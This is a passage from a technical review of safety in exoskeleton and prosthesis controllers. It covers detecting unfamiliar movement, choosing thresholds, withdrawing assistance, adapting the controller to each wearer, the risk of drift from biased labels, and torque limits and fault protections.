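F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on the share of test windows that are familiar. Going by the reported precision, about a fifth of the recorded windows were familiar, against 57 per cent outdoors. (The paper gives 57.1 per cent as the unfamiliar share, apparently with the labels reversed.) With the outdoor error rates and the earlier mix of familiar and unfamiliar activities, F1 would have been about 71 per cent. Most of the steadiness in F1 comes from the change in the mix, although Tourk and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the detector generalises well.

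Outdoors, the boots withheld help in 9.9 per cent of familiar windows and gave it in 15.7 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Some of the increase comes from changes of activity, which the recordings did not include, and much of it comes from the stairs, where the detector was right 71.1 per cent of the time. Those steps were 15 cm high and 41 cm deep, a slope of about 20 degrees, and the detector often mistook them for a ramp. On a standard staircase, with a slope of about 32 degrees, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time. Excluding the outdoor stairs, the boots gave help in 9.1 per cent of unfamiliar windows.

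When a wearer changed to an unfamiliar movement, assistance took an average of 0.33 seconds to stop. Detection took about 0.20 seconds, and the belt took another 0.12 seconds to go slack. In 5 of 11 of these changes, the wearer received mistimed torque, which lasted 0.29 seconds on average and peaked at 17 N m. Late torque of about this size pointed the toe downwards in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

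In a one-second stride, each leg swings for only about 0.4 seconds. A detector with this delay can protect the wearer in the steps after a change of movement, but it does little during the step in which the change happens. A trip over a kerb, or an unexpected step off one, may be over before the belt is slack.

The boots were also slow to resume assistance. In the second around each change of activity, they withheld help in about half of the familiar windows. This matters little to a healthy wearer, but someone who walks in short bouts, as most people do, would get much less assistance than one would expect from the overall figures.

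### Choosing where to draw the line

Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar movement and interrupts more ordinary walking. The right compromise depends on the harm from each error. Let p be the probability that the torque is wrong, H the harm of applying it when it is wrong, and L the harm of withdrawing it when it is right. Withdrawal is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (H + L)

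If a wrong push is ten times as harmful as withholding a correct one, the device should switch off once p, the probability of a wrong push, exceeds 9 per cent; if the two are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Tourk and colleagues' percentile rule ignores both harms, so it would set the same threshold for a healthy hiker and a frail patient.

To use this rule, a designer needs a well-calibrated p, meaning that predictions of 75 per cent come true 75 per cent of the time. Tourk and colleagues converted their score to the probability that a movement was unfamiliar, and on the three recorded people it was off by about 3 percentage points on average. That is encouraging, but they used data from those same people to make the conversion. This probability is also only a substitute for p, because the controller may still apply a useful torque during an unfamiliar movement.

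The intended false alarm rate did not hold for new people either. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, a user would lose 18 seconds of assistance in an hour of walking, whereas at the outdoor rate of 9.9 per cent they would lose about six minutes. The rate was probably higher partly because the seven networks' outputs agree unusually well on their training data. If the false alarms were spread evenly over strides, they would also exceed Wu and Stirling's recommended limit of 5 to 7 per cent missed strides.

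Conformal prediction is a statistical method designed for this problem. Instead of reusing the training data, it sets the threshold from n separate calibration scores. For a false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. As long as the new score comes from the same population, it will exceed the threshold with a probability of at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution.

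For a user-independent device, n must be the number of people, because thousands of windows from one person are nearly identical. With nine people, the smallest α the method can guarantee is 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent. A guarantee of 5 per cent requires 19 people, and 1 per cent requires 99. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that other researchers have used unsafe examples to control the miss rate instead. For a leg exoskeleton, the unsafe examples would have to include near-falls. Nobody appears to have published a test of conformal prediction on a wearable robot.

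Even a large calibration group helps only people who resemble its members. *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment*, a review of software that predicts falls, found that none of its 11 studies included anyone with a prosthesis or orthosis. It argues that these people would move differently enough to invalidate the predicted probabilities for them. The same argument applies to a threshold taken from able-bodied walkers.

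### Unfamiliar movement and dangerous movement

A detector of this kind measures how closely a movement resembles the training data, not whether the torque is wrong or whether a wrong torque would hurt anyone.

Controllers can give useful assistance during some unfamiliar movements. The network that Molinaro and colleagues built for the hip and knee did well on the nine activities left out of its training, but a strict detector might have switched the device off for all of them. The main choice is between widening the range of movements a controller can handle and detecting movements outside that range. A detector could run alongside a joint-moment network, but the best version from Tourk and colleagues needs gait phase labels and has so far been used only to safeguard assistance during walking and jogging.

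The opposite case, label shift, is more worrying. When someone leans on crutches, for example, the knee needs less torque, but the joint-angle readings can still resemble the training data. Seven networks trained on the same data would all make the same mistake, so their disagreement score would be low and the device would apply the wrong torque.

Tourk and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and danger are different but argue that they often coincide. Their detector is best at recognising the movements least like walking, such as jumping or hanging with the feet in the air, when a push at the ankle makes least sense. The movements it misses tend to be similar to walking, so the controller's assistance may still be useful.

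That argument is plausible for a lunge on flat ground, but it fails for the shallow staircase. The detector often missed the staircase because the sensor readings resembled those from a ramp. Yet catching a toe on a stair can lead to a much longer fall than catching it on a pavement. The amount of harm depends on the wearer's surroundings, which boots that sense only motion cannot detect. Tourk and colleagues did not measure near-falls or injuries, so their experiment shows that the detector can switch assistance on and off, but not whether this prevents falls.

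### When switching off is itself a hazard

For a healthy person on level ground, switching assistance off is a reasonable fallback. The wearer's own muscles can supply all the torque, and people adjusted within a few strides in the earlier experiments with missed pushes. The boots still add weight to the feet, and a belt that goes slack halfway through a push cuts it unnaturally short. These problems seem minor compared with a 17 N m push while the foot is in the air.

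After a stroke, the assistance may be doing something the wearer cannot do. The case study *Autonomous Powered Ankle Exoskeleton Improves Foot Clearance and Knee Hyperextension After Stroke* reports that the device lifted the front of the foot at the start of the swing with at most 0.06 N m/kg, or about 4.5 N m for a 75 kg person. This torque is small for an exoskeleton, but it helped keep the toe off the ground.

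With the device, the knee on the affected side also bent slightly under load, and the muscles produced 0.29 N m/kg of straightening torque there. Without it, they produced almost none (0.01 N m/kg) because the joint rested in an over-straightened position.

Suppose a person who relies on the device to lift the toe reaches a staircase, and the detector correctly classifies stairs as unfamiliar. Assistance switches off just as the toe has to clear the edge of the first step. The knee, which had been bending normally, may also snap back under the body's weight. No study has tested this on a patient, and such a test would be difficult to justify, but the mechanics suggest that switching assistance off could cause a trip even when the detector is right. Turning off the push but keeping the toe lift might be safer, since lifting the toe is useful in most kinds of stepping.

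A patient's device could also have the opposite problem and hardly ever switch on. Tourk and colleagues expect that the detector may classify walking after an injury or illness as unfamiliar, and they propose training on patients or calibrating the detector for particular groups. Until someone does this, the people who most need assistance may get less of it than others. The usual statistics would not count their missing assistance as an error, because the detector would have correctly classified their movement as different from the training data.

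If a full-support exoskeleton drops to zero torque, the wearer's legs fold. The rule for choosing a threshold also fails here, because it assumes that switching off does no harm when the torque is wrong. A badly timed torque that still holds the knee straight may be better than none, so there may be no value of p at which switching off is the best choice. Locking the joints is safer while the wearer is standing. In mid-step, however, the body keeps moving forward over the locked leg, so the device would have to finish the step before stopping, which requires a good estimate of its own position.

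*Proprioceptive State Estimation for Lower-Limb Exoskeleton via Factor Graphs* (2026) presents a method for making that estimate on Atalante, a full-support exoskeleton that walks without crutches. The method combines readings from joint encoders, five inertial sensors and eight force sensors. It keeps a short history and repeatedly finds the sequence of positions that best fits all of it, so later readings can correct an earlier mistake. Most existing estimators keep only the latest estimate and correct it with each new reading. The team checked the method against motion capture while the exoskeleton walked. Better estimates reduce the need for a fallback but do not provide one.

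### Withdrawing gradually

Tourk and colleagues recommend that future versions scale the torque smoothly up and down. If the alarm is false, this gives the wearer time to take over. If the alarm is correct, the wrong torque lasts longer. Fading a 17 N m push to zero over 0.3 seconds adds

½ × 17 N m × 0.3 s ≈ 2.6 N m s

of turning impulse, compared with the average of 3.7 N m s that wearers received in the five mistimed cases. A slow fade therefore suits doubtful cases, and a fast one suits cases where the score is far above the threshold.

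Liu and colleagues smooth the software's decisions instead of the torque, although their software classifies terrain and does not detect unfamiliar movement. A majority vote over recent classifications removes isolated errors. Hysteresis, which means requiring stronger evidence to leave a mode than to stay in it, prevents the device from switching rapidly back and forth between two modes, and interpolation blends the old command into the new one. The study tested six people. For people left out of training, 89.5 per cent of single classifications were correct, leaving about one in ten for the vote to correct. Each classification uses two seconds of data, however, so the device may stay in the old mode for a step or two on a new surface.

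An elbow exoskeleton offers a version with no on-off switch. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation for Uncertainty-Aware Compliant Assistance*, use a network that generates several possible arm movements for the next moment. The device guides the arm towards their average with a stiffness K, which changes according to

dK/dt = −2γ · K · s

Here γ is a positive constant and s is the latest change in the spread of the predictions. When the predictions spread out, the guidance softens, but K never falls to zero. The motor also keeps supporting the estimated weight of the forearm and the load, so a person lifting a box does not suddenly have to bear its full weight.

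Seven people who had supplied no training data tried the device on 13 tasks. The spread predicted the error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. The arm was about 4 degrees from the predicted path in the group of samples with the least spread and about 24 degrees from it in the group with the most. Compared with a controller that softened only after the arm had left the path, this one reduced the force between arm and device from 4.4 to 3.8 newtons with no added weight, and from 14.6 to 13.5 newtons with 5 kg.

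The experiment tested new people on the same tasks used in training, so it did not test unfamiliar movement. The rule also has a weakness with unfamiliar movement. Because s depends on changes in the spread, the guidance stops softening once the spread levels off, even at a high value. For a leg device, the equivalent would be to keep supporting the body's weight while easing off the push that moves the leg, and nobody seems to have tested this with patients.

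### Other sources of doubt and other responses

*Environmental Context Prediction for Lower Limb Prostheses With Uncertainty Quantification*, by Zhong, da Silva and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that can make predictions spread out. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little or too narrow training data, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. A network trained indoors should show epistemic uncertainty on a lawn, which more training data would eliminate. More data would not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty caused by a blurred image. Differences between Tourk and colleagues' networks mainly reflect epistemic uncertainty. The spread in Ma and colleagues' predictions can also mean that people do the same familiar task in different ways, which is no reason to doubt the controller's reliability.

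Zhong and colleagues' software recognises six types of ground from a camera on the wearer's glasses or leg, up to four seconds ahead. It runs the same network 40 times on each image, each time with a random tenth of its units switched off, and compares the results to measure uncertainty. This approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight rather than one. A second network turns the uncertainty measures into one calibrated probability. If that probability is low, the device could warn the user or change to a default safe mode. A camera could have distinguished the shallow stairs in Tourk and colleagues' study from a ramp before the wearer reached them.

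Seven able-bodied people and one man with a below-knee amputation wore the cameras, but the team had not yet tried the software in a robotic device (NC State, 2020). The safe mode was only a suggestion, and the stroke example shows that a mode safe for everyone would be hard to define.

Many exoskeletons track the stride with Bayesian filters, which predict the next sensor reading and correct their estimate when the actual reading differs. That difference offers another warning sign. After a stumble, a filter's estimate can settle on the wrong part of the stride and stay there. Simulations based on recordings of able-bodied walking suggest that fairly simple changes let the filter correct this in most cases, but they don't include the wearer's reactions to the wrong torque before the estimate recovers.

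If only one sensor seems unreliable, the software can discount it and keep working. Trajdos and Kurzynski (2025) do this for a hand prosthesis in *Cascade of one-class classifier ensemble and dynamic naive Bayes classifier*. A set of one-class classifiers checks the muscle signals for contamination, and a second classifier takes the result into account when identifying the intended grip. They tested the method on recorded signals, so it is unclear how users would respond to a prosthesis that changes how it interprets their muscle signals mid-grasp.

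A controller can also respond to a mismatch by adding torque. *An ecologically-controlled exoskeleton can improve balance recovery after slippage* (Monaco, 2017) describes a hip exoskeleton that learns the rhythm of the wearer's stride and predicts the hip angle. When the real angle departs from the prediction, the software treats this as a slip, and the motors apply torques at both hips to help restore balance. Tourk and colleagues' boots would stop applying torque in response to the same kind of mismatch. Which response is better depends on the cause, because a torque that helps after a slip could unbalance someone who was starting to sit down.

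## Adapting to the wearer during use

Switching assistance off protects people whose movement is unfamiliar to the controller, but leaves them without help. Online adaptation instead uses their strides as new training data. Each update uses a signal from the wearer and changes the controller's torque, and the wearer's response becomes the next signal. Force plates or breathing equipment can provide a reliable signal in a laboratory, but elsewhere the device has only its own sensors. If their signal is misleading, the updates can make the assistance worse.

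### Labelling strides after they end

Gait phase is easier to determine afterwards than at the time. While a leg is swinging, the software can only guess when the heel will land. Once it has landed, the phase at any earlier instant t in that stride is

φ(t) = 100 · (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are two successive landings of the same heel. The software pairs these labels with the stored sensor readings, trains the network a little further on them, and uses the new version for the next strides.

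In *AI Systems for Improving Biomechanics of the Mobility Impaired with Wearable Robots*, Young, Bhakta and Kang adapted the gait phase estimates of a hip exoskeleton worn by eight able-bodied people and six stroke survivors. The network had been trained on able-bodied people and at first timed the torque much worse for the stroke survivors. After ten rounds of updates, timing improved by 65.9 per cent for the stroke survivors and 40.9 per cent for the able-bodied group, leaving both groups with nearly the same accuracy. Georgia Tech's later announcement of this work, *The Robotic Breakthrough That Could Help Stroke Survivors Reclaim Their Stride*, reports that the network learned a person's gait in one to two minutes of walking and reduced errors by 70 per cent. These results are good evidence that a network trained on able-bodied gait can learn the timing of a stroke survivor's stride.

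Song and Kang extended the method to several activities. Nine able-bodied people imitated a stroke survivor's gait by wearing a brace on the right knee and timing their steps to a metronome. The software updated the network every third time each heel landed, using the two latest strides. Each update took about 1.5 seconds. The timing error started at around 15 per cent of a stride and stayed below 10 per cent after the first 30-second activity.

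However, force plates in the treadmill detected the heel landings, so the device did not yet produce its own labels. The experimenters also supplied the software with the current activity so it could choose the torque curve. Outside the laboratory, pressure insoles or motion sensors would have to detect the landings, and they would be less accurate.

### Starting from a network that learns quickly

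Ordinary training looks for network weights that work well on average. Meta-learning looks for weights that work well after a small amount of further training. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Adaptation Across Users and Tasks for Exoskeletons via Meta-Learning*, applied it to an elbow exoskeleton. For each training task m, the network's weights θ take one step that reduces the error Lₘ on part of the data:

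θ′ₘ = θ − α ∇Lₘ(θ)

Here α is the size of the step and ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. The training program then measures the error of θ′ₘ on other recordings of the same task, L′ₘ, and moves the starting weights so that this later error becomes smaller:

θ ← θ − γ ∇ Σ L′ₘ(θ′ₘ)

with γ as another step size. The training movements came from public videos and motion-capture recordings of 42 tasks, such as tai chi and handling objects.

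A new user first performs the task once with the motor off. The recording needs no separate labels, because the network learns to predict the elbow angle at the next instant, which is already in the recording. After five update steps, the network generates a movement for the motor to follow.

Five first-time users, with an average age of 26, tried the device on three tasks. Compared with unassisted movement, activity in a muscle that bends the elbow fell by 37 per cent when they lifted a dumbbell and by 54 per cent when they made an "OK" gesture. Ma and colleagues do not report how well the network did before the five steps, so readers cannot tell how much of the benefit came from adaptation and how much from having a motor. The controller also supported the estimated weight of the load, which would relieve the muscle even if the predicted movement were only roughly right.

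This procedure amounts to a very short calibration for each task. It is safer because a bad update cannot push the arm while the network is learning. But someone who needs the exoskeleton to lift a bucket cannot demonstrate the lift unaided.

### Learning an activity without labels

Software can detect the end of a stride from the heel landing, but no comparable event shows that the wearer is on a ramp. Bonyani and colleagues address this with a large "teacher" network and a small "student". The teacher has 25 classifiers that share five feature extractors, which summarise the raw signals. It trains on labelled recordings from other people and unlabelled ones from the new user. Training first adjusts the classifiers so that their outputs for the new user's data differ as much as possible while they still classify the labelled data correctly. It then adjusts the extractors to reduce those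 differences, which makes the new user's signals look more like the labelled ones. After many repetitions, the teacher's averaged outputs become the labels for the student.

The researchers tested this on public recordings of ten healthy people walking on various surfaces and eight doing everyday activities and sports. They left out the labels of one person at a time. The table gives the average accuracy for that person, with the standard deviation.

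| Software | Walking surfaces | Daily activities and sports |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier, not adapted | 85.3% ± 3.9 | 92.2% ± 3.3 |
| Neural network, not adapted | 88.5% ± 5.4 | 90.2% ± 6.1 |
| Teacher | 95.6% ± 1.6 | 98.2% ± 4.3 |
| Student | 96.7% ± 1.6 | 98.9% ± 4.1 |

On the walking recordings, adaptation cut the error from 11.5 to 3.3 per cent and made it vary much less between people, so fewer of them would get poor results. The student model takes 1 millisecond to classify a movement, compared with 5.8 milliseconds for the teacher.

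Adapting takes far longer than classifying. The software went through 70 per cent of the new user's recording 100 times, and the test used a random 30 per cent of the same recording. The results therefore apply to someone who has already supplied plenty of data, not to a wearer's first minutes of use. The test also involved no motor, so a wrong classification could not alter the next movement.

### Searching for better assistance

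Even a perfect estimate of the wearer's movement leaves open how much torque to apply and when. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, searched for these settings without breathing equipment. They used earlier recordings of ten people walking with about 3,600 torque patterns to train a model that compares two patterns, i and j, and estimates the probability that i requires less energy:

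pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · Δᵢⱼ))

Δᵢⱼ contains the differences in ankle angle, ankle speed and torque settings, and w contains the learned weights. A pattern's score is the sum of its probabilities against all the others. A search algorithm then generates new patterns close to those that scored best. In a treadmill test with nine people, this took 32 minutes, a quarter of the time needed with breathing measurements, and its settings were within 5 per cent of those found by the slower method.

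Ten people then wore a portable version on a public pavement and walked in short bouts for an hour. Each pattern needed 44 uninterrupted steps. With the resulting settings, they chose to walk 9 per cent faster than in normal shoes and used 17 per cent less energy over a given distance. This was about twice the benefit of settings that adjusted to speed but not to the person. Some of that advantage may be because the general settings were averages from treadmill tests, while the personal ones came from walking outdoors. Everyone also had at least eight hours of practice with powered ankle exoskeletons.

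Helen Huang's group uses reinforcement learning to tune powered prosthetic knees. *Human-prosthesis cooperation* (Fylstra, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that adjusts the knee's stiffness, resting angle and damping in each of four parts of the stride, making 12 settings in all. After every four strides, it compares the knee's movement with a typical able-bodied pattern and changes the settings. Tuning ends when the peak angles are within 2 degrees of that pattern and the timings within 3 per cent in eight of ten consecutive rounds. Ten rounds take about two minutes of walking.

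Seven able-bodied people and four with amputations used the system on a treadmill at 0.6 metres a second. An experimenter had already tuned the knee by hand during training, which took most of them several visits. The algorithm therefore refined a knee that people could already walk on, and the study does not show that it could safely fit one from the start.

*A robotic assistance personalization control approach* reports a similar pilot on a hip exoskeleton. Five healthy people imitated a stroke survivor's uneven gait, and the controller brought a measure of asymmetry from 8.8 to −0.5 per cent in less than four minutes.

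### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a heel sensor reports every landing 50 milliseconds late. In a one-second stride, all the labels are then late by 5 per cent. If e is the network's timing error after n updates, b the error in the labels, and k the share of the gap that each update closes, then

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ + k(b − eₙ)

In this example, b = 5 and k = 0.5. One wearer starts with a timing error of 15 per cent, and another, whom the original network already suits, starts with 1 per cent. The software can measure only the gap between the network and its own labels.

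| Updates | Wearer 1, true error | Wearer 1, measured error | Wearer 2, true error | Wearer 2, measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The true error approaches 5 per cent for both wearers and stays there. Adaptation helps the first wearer a great deal, but it makes the timing almost five times worse for the second, even though the device's own records show steady improvement. Smaller updates would only delay this result. Engineers can subtract a constant delay once they have measured it independently, but a delay that differs between legs or changes with the floor is much harder to correct.

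The outcome can be worse if the labels partly depend on the network's own output. If each label repeats a fraction c of the network's current error and adds a bias b, the error settles at

e = b / (1 − c)

A bias of 1 per cent then grows to 5 per cent when c is 0.8. When c reaches 1, the error rises by k·b at every update without settling. With k = 0.5, it grows by 10 percentage points in 20 updates, which take just over a minute at Song and Kang's rate.

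Teacher-student adaptation comes closest to this case. If the teacher classifies all of a new user's ramp steps as level walking, the student learns to do the same. One of the training rules also rewards confident answers, right or wrong. Bonyani and colleagues' accuracy suggests that such errors were uncommon among healthy people, but someone with an unusual gait is more likely both to need adaptation and to receive wrong labels. Song and Kang's experiment could not reveal the problem because force plates supplied accurate labels.

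### Forgetting an earlier activity

A network that keeps training on level walking can lose what it had learned about ramps. Song and Kang induced this kind of loss after the network had adapted to six combinations of speed and slope. Participants walked at one combination for five minutes, then at each of the other five for ten seconds.

The study compared ordinary adaptation with experience replay, which stores some earlier strides and mixes up to four of them into each update. The store keeps one example of each type of stride, classified by shape and duration, so new strides from an hour of walking in a corridor mostly replace other corridor strides. After the five minutes, the timing error averaged 8.0 per cent without replay and 4.9 per cent with it, or 88 and 54 milliseconds in a 1.1-second stride. Replay also reduced the torque error from 1.18 to 0.84 N m. The improvement was clearest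 when the speed had changed and was not statistically significant when only the slope had changed.

Storing a random selection of past strides worked about as well as the organised store in a ten-minute test with three people. The organised store did better only in a simulation that repeated their recordings for three hours. The random store filled up with strides from the common activity, and its torque error rose to about 1.3 N m, compared with 0.86 N m for the organised one. The simulation is weaker evidence because it had no wearer to respond to the controller, but three hours is closer to a day's use than ten minutes.

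The experiment did not include a network that never adapted. Since the error started at around 15 per cent, even the version that forgot probably worked better for these participants than no adaptation would have. That may not be true for a wearer whom the original network already suited, particularly on a staircase after a long level walk.

### Trying out settings on a person

An optimiser discovers that a setting is bad by applying it to the wearer. In Slade and colleagues' treadmill test, the search went through eight batches of eight patterns, or 64 in all. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a stumble, the probability of at least one would be

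1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47 per cent

The 1 per cent figure is invented and probably far too high for healthy adults, but the example shows how small risks add up during a search. *Improving Walking Economy With an Ankle Exoskeleton Prior to Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that some trial patterns may be uncomfortable and that this discomfort can make the result inaccurate. A wearer who tenses up against one pattern may still be tense when the next one starts.

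The search also tends to move towards the edge of the permitted range if the score keeps improving in that direction. Outdoors, several of Slade and colleagues' participants ended up with the highest torque the device could produce, 54 N m. That limit was based on the motor's strength rather than a judgement about what was safe for each person.

### Saving energy at the expense of balance

Slade and colleagues' model tends to give better scores to larger and later torques, and to a foot that points further down as the toe leaves the ground. Late torque had a similar effect in Peng and colleagues' experiment, at some risk to toe clearance. The model penalises a push-off that starts too early or moves the ankle too fast, which favours smooth movement. But its score represents energy use, so a pattern that saved energy while reducing toe clearance could still score best. There is no evidence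 that this made anyone less steady in the experiment, whose main outcomes were speed and energy use.

A designer could instead minimise a combined cost

J = E + λR

where E is energy use, R is the risk of a stumble and λ sets how much that risk counts. The difficulty is measuring R. If a setting causes one stumble in 10,000 steps, a trial of 44 steps will almost never reveal it. The optimiser therefore has to use a substitute. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVE*, a study of an adaptive hip exoskeleton, reward low muscle activity and effort but also penalise body sway and uneven steps. Such measures can miss a problem, since those that Naseri and colleagues recorded stayed within their normal range even when prosthesis users felt a large disturbance.

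Other objectives have similar gaps. *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* describes four hours of training and optimisation for people aged 65 and over, with an objective that combines walking speed and energy use. Neither measures balance, which matters more at that age. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the wearer's preference as the objective. People would presumably reject a setting that made them feel unstable, but the wearers in Peng and colleagues' study could not reliably notice timing changes that may be large enough to affect toe clearance.

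### Two learners at once

The wearer also learns during use. In *Learning to walk with a wearable robot in 880 simple steps*, Haufe, Kober and colleagues (2021) asked eight healthy men who had never used a wearable robot to walk uphill in a soft suit that supported the hip and knee. Their leg movements changed mostly within the first minute. The energy saving took about ten minutes, or 880 steps, to develop fully, and averaged 5.1 per cent compared with wearing the suit without assistance. An older ankle study that they cite found a larger change. Energy use was 7 per cent higher at first and 10 per cent lower after three half-hour sessions, so an optimiser that evaluated this assistance in its first few minutes would have rejected it.

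Slade and colleagues could have tested 20 patterns in their outdoor search in the time those men needed to adapt. With a new wearer, later patterns might score better simply because the person had practiced more. Slade and colleagues reduced this problem by using experienced people and ignoring the first six strides of each pattern. Waiting 880 steps each time would be impractical, since 64 patterns would take more than ten hours of walking. Haufe and colleagues recommend allowing enough time for most of the adaptation to happen, and suggest that some people with neurological impairments may never adapt fully.

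Two learners can also overcorrect for each other. Suppose that a movement needs some total torque, and let ε be the amount by which the person and the motor together miss it. If the person corrects a fraction p of the error at each step and the device a fraction d, then

εₙ₊₁ = (1 − p − d) εₙ

If only the wearer adapts, with p = 1.2, an error of 10 N m becomes −2 and then 0.4 N m, quickly shrinking toward zero. The same happens if only the device adapts, with d = 1.2. If both adapt at once, the error goes from 10 to −14 to 19.6 N m and keeps growing. Real people are more complicated, but the example shows why a device tested on a passive wearer may become unstable with an active one, and why slow updates are usually safer.

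Whichever adapts faster, the device or the wearer, also ends up supplying more of the added torque. If the device corrects three times as fast as the wearer, it supplies three quarters of that torque. That may suit a hiker, but it could defeat the purpose of rehabilitation. *Assist-as-needed Hip Exoskeleton Control for Gait Asymmetry Correction via Human-in-the-loop Optimization* (2025) therefore includes both gait performance and the stroke patient's active participation in its optimization objective.

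Huang's group found that the prosthetic knee's peak angles reached their targets more easily than its timings, because the user decides when the foot lands and leaves the ground. Fylstra and colleagues showed users on a screen how long they stood on the prosthesis and asked them to keep that time steady. This shortened tuning for able-bodied participants but not for those with amputations, so a method of cooperation developed with able-bodied people may not help the intended users.

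A device could in principle wait until its wearer has adapted to it before it starts optimising its assistance. *Real-Time Estimation of User Adaptation During Hip Exosuit-Assisted Walking* uses variation in step timing and hip movement to estimate how far the wearer has adapted. For people outside the training data, 59.2 per cent of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true level. The estimates are too inaccurate to be the only basis for deciding when to start optimising.

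### Bounds, checks and a way back

The simplest safeguard is to let adaptation change only part of the controller. Song and Kang update just the last layer of their network and freeze the rest, which has 18 times as many parameters. OLIVE keeps the whole original controller W₀ and adds a smaller correction:

W = W₀ + α·ABᵀ

A and B are narrow tables of numbers that change during use, and α, between 0 and 1, scales the correction. Six healthy adults wore the device on level ground, stairs, slopes and cobblestones, and the effort score levelled off after about 1,800 steps. When Liu and colleagues removed α, a 0-to-1 stability score based on the movement of the body's centre of mass fell from 0.91 to 0.84. So people have tested this safeguard only for its effect on ordinary walking.

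OLIVE's protection is weaker than it first appears. The correction cannot be larger than the product of the sizes of A and B, but both can grow, and the paper gives no fixed ceiling for them. α also rises when the software detects a change in movement or fatigue, so the learned correction has the most influence in unfamiliar conditions, where it has had the least data. A cautious designer might prefer to reduce its influence there. A fixed limit on how far the adapted torque can differ from the original would be easier to verify.

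Another safeguard is to test each update on earlier strides that the software has set aside, and to accept it only if the error on them does not rise. Song and Kang's software already calculates the error on every stored stride, but it uses the result to choose strides for replay and sends every update to the controller. It excludes stored strides with errors above 20 per cent from replay, which may keep out some bad examples. This test would not catch the late heel sensor, however, because the stored labels would be late too. Detecting that fault requires a second source of timing, such as an occasional check on a force plate.

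If a bad version gets through, the device can return to a stored one. In OLIVE, setting α to zero restores the original controller at once. Deciding when to switch back is harder, because the device's own error may be low even when the controller is bad, and a sudden change mid-step would itself mistime the torque. Neither Song and Kang nor Liu and colleagues report deliberately corrupting a controller and checking whether it recovered before the wearer was in difficulty. Of these safeguards, only limits on what can change have been part of controllers worn by people, while validation and rollback remain proposals.

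### Adaptive control or a fixed controller

When a controller is fixed, engineers can learn something about every wearer's device from a fault that one wearer finds, but after an hour of adaptation, each wearer has a different controller. Testing every combination of low, middle and high values would take 3 tests for one adjustable setting, 81 for the four in Slade and colleagues' torque pattern, and 531,441 for the 12 in the prosthetic knee. OLIVE can change up to 4,096 numbers. Engineers cannot test every possible controller, so they have to test the learning process itself, including how it handles bad data. Software that changes after approval also raises regulatory questions.

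The benefits of adaptation can justify that work. OLIVE scored 0.67 for effort reduction and 0.91 for stability, while a fixed network that started from the same base scored 0.45 and 0.76. For stroke survivors, adaptation removed about two thirds of the timing error. But adaptation helps less where a fixed controller already works well. Young and colleagues also used software trained on other people to estimate walking speed and slope for seven users of a powered knee and ankle prosthesis. Its average errors were below 0.1 metres a second for speed and 1 degree for slope, comparable to those of software trained on the user's own data.

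For most patients, the safest use of current methods is probably to let the controller adapt for a few minutes under supervision, then freeze it and test that version before they go home. Learning a gait takes one to two minutes according to Georgia Tech, which fits easily into an appointment and is shorter than the 20 minutes Reznick and colleagues needed for manual tuning. Supervision would also restore the professional check that user-independent control removes. A frozen controller cannot adjust to fatigue or a slipping strap, and Georgia Tech also reports that a stroke survivor's stride can change from one day to the next. To handle such changes, the device could keep adjusting one or two quantities, such as the timing of the torque, within a range that engineers have tested at both ends.

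## Torque limits, fault handling and stumble recovery

Engineers can limit the harm from a wrong torque without knowing why it is wrong. A cap of 15 N m limits the torque in the same way whether a strap has slipped, the network has mistaken stairs for a ramp or adaptation has drifted. Such protections range from simple caps to controllers that help the wearer recover from a stumble.

### Simple limits

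Aueawattthanaphisut, Srichaisak and Ieochai (2025), in *Neurotremor*, describe an arm device whose software applies two common limits:

|τ(t)| ≤ τ_max and |τ(t) − τ(t − Δt)| ≤ Δτ_max

The software caps the torque τ and how much it can change from one control cycle to the next. It also cuts power if the motor stalls. Most wearable robots combine software limits like these with hardware protections.

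| Protection | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Torque cap | Very large torques | Bad timing or the wrong direction, below the cap |
| Limit on rate of change | Jerks and brief spikes | Errors that build up gradually |
| Joint range limit in software | Commands that push a joint past a set angle | Wrong torque within the range; a faulty angle sensor |
| Mechanical stop | Over-straightening, even after a software fault | Wrong torque within the range |
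| Back-drivable motor | A joint that resists the wearer when power is off | Wrong torque while power is on; loss of needed support |
| Watchdog timer | A program that freezes | A program that runs on time but computes the wrong torque |
| Emergency stop | Lasting faults that someone notices | Anything faster than a person's reaction |

A range limit on the knee does not prevent the leg from folding while someone is standing on it, because the limit must allow the knee to bend past 90 degrees for sitting.

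A back-drivable motor turns easily when the wearer moves the joint. The hip exoskeleton in *Proactive Stability Augmentation for Voluntary Human Motion* (Yu, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) resists with only about 0.1 N m when its motors are off. Such low resistance is ideal when a healthy wearer's device loses power, but in a full-support device it would let the leg collapse.

A watchdog timer cuts the power unless the program resets it every few milliseconds. An emergency stop depends on a person, who needs several tenths of a second to see a problem and press the button. The mistimed torques in Tourk and colleagues' outdoor trial would usually have ended before someone could press it.

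### Why a weak device is forgiving

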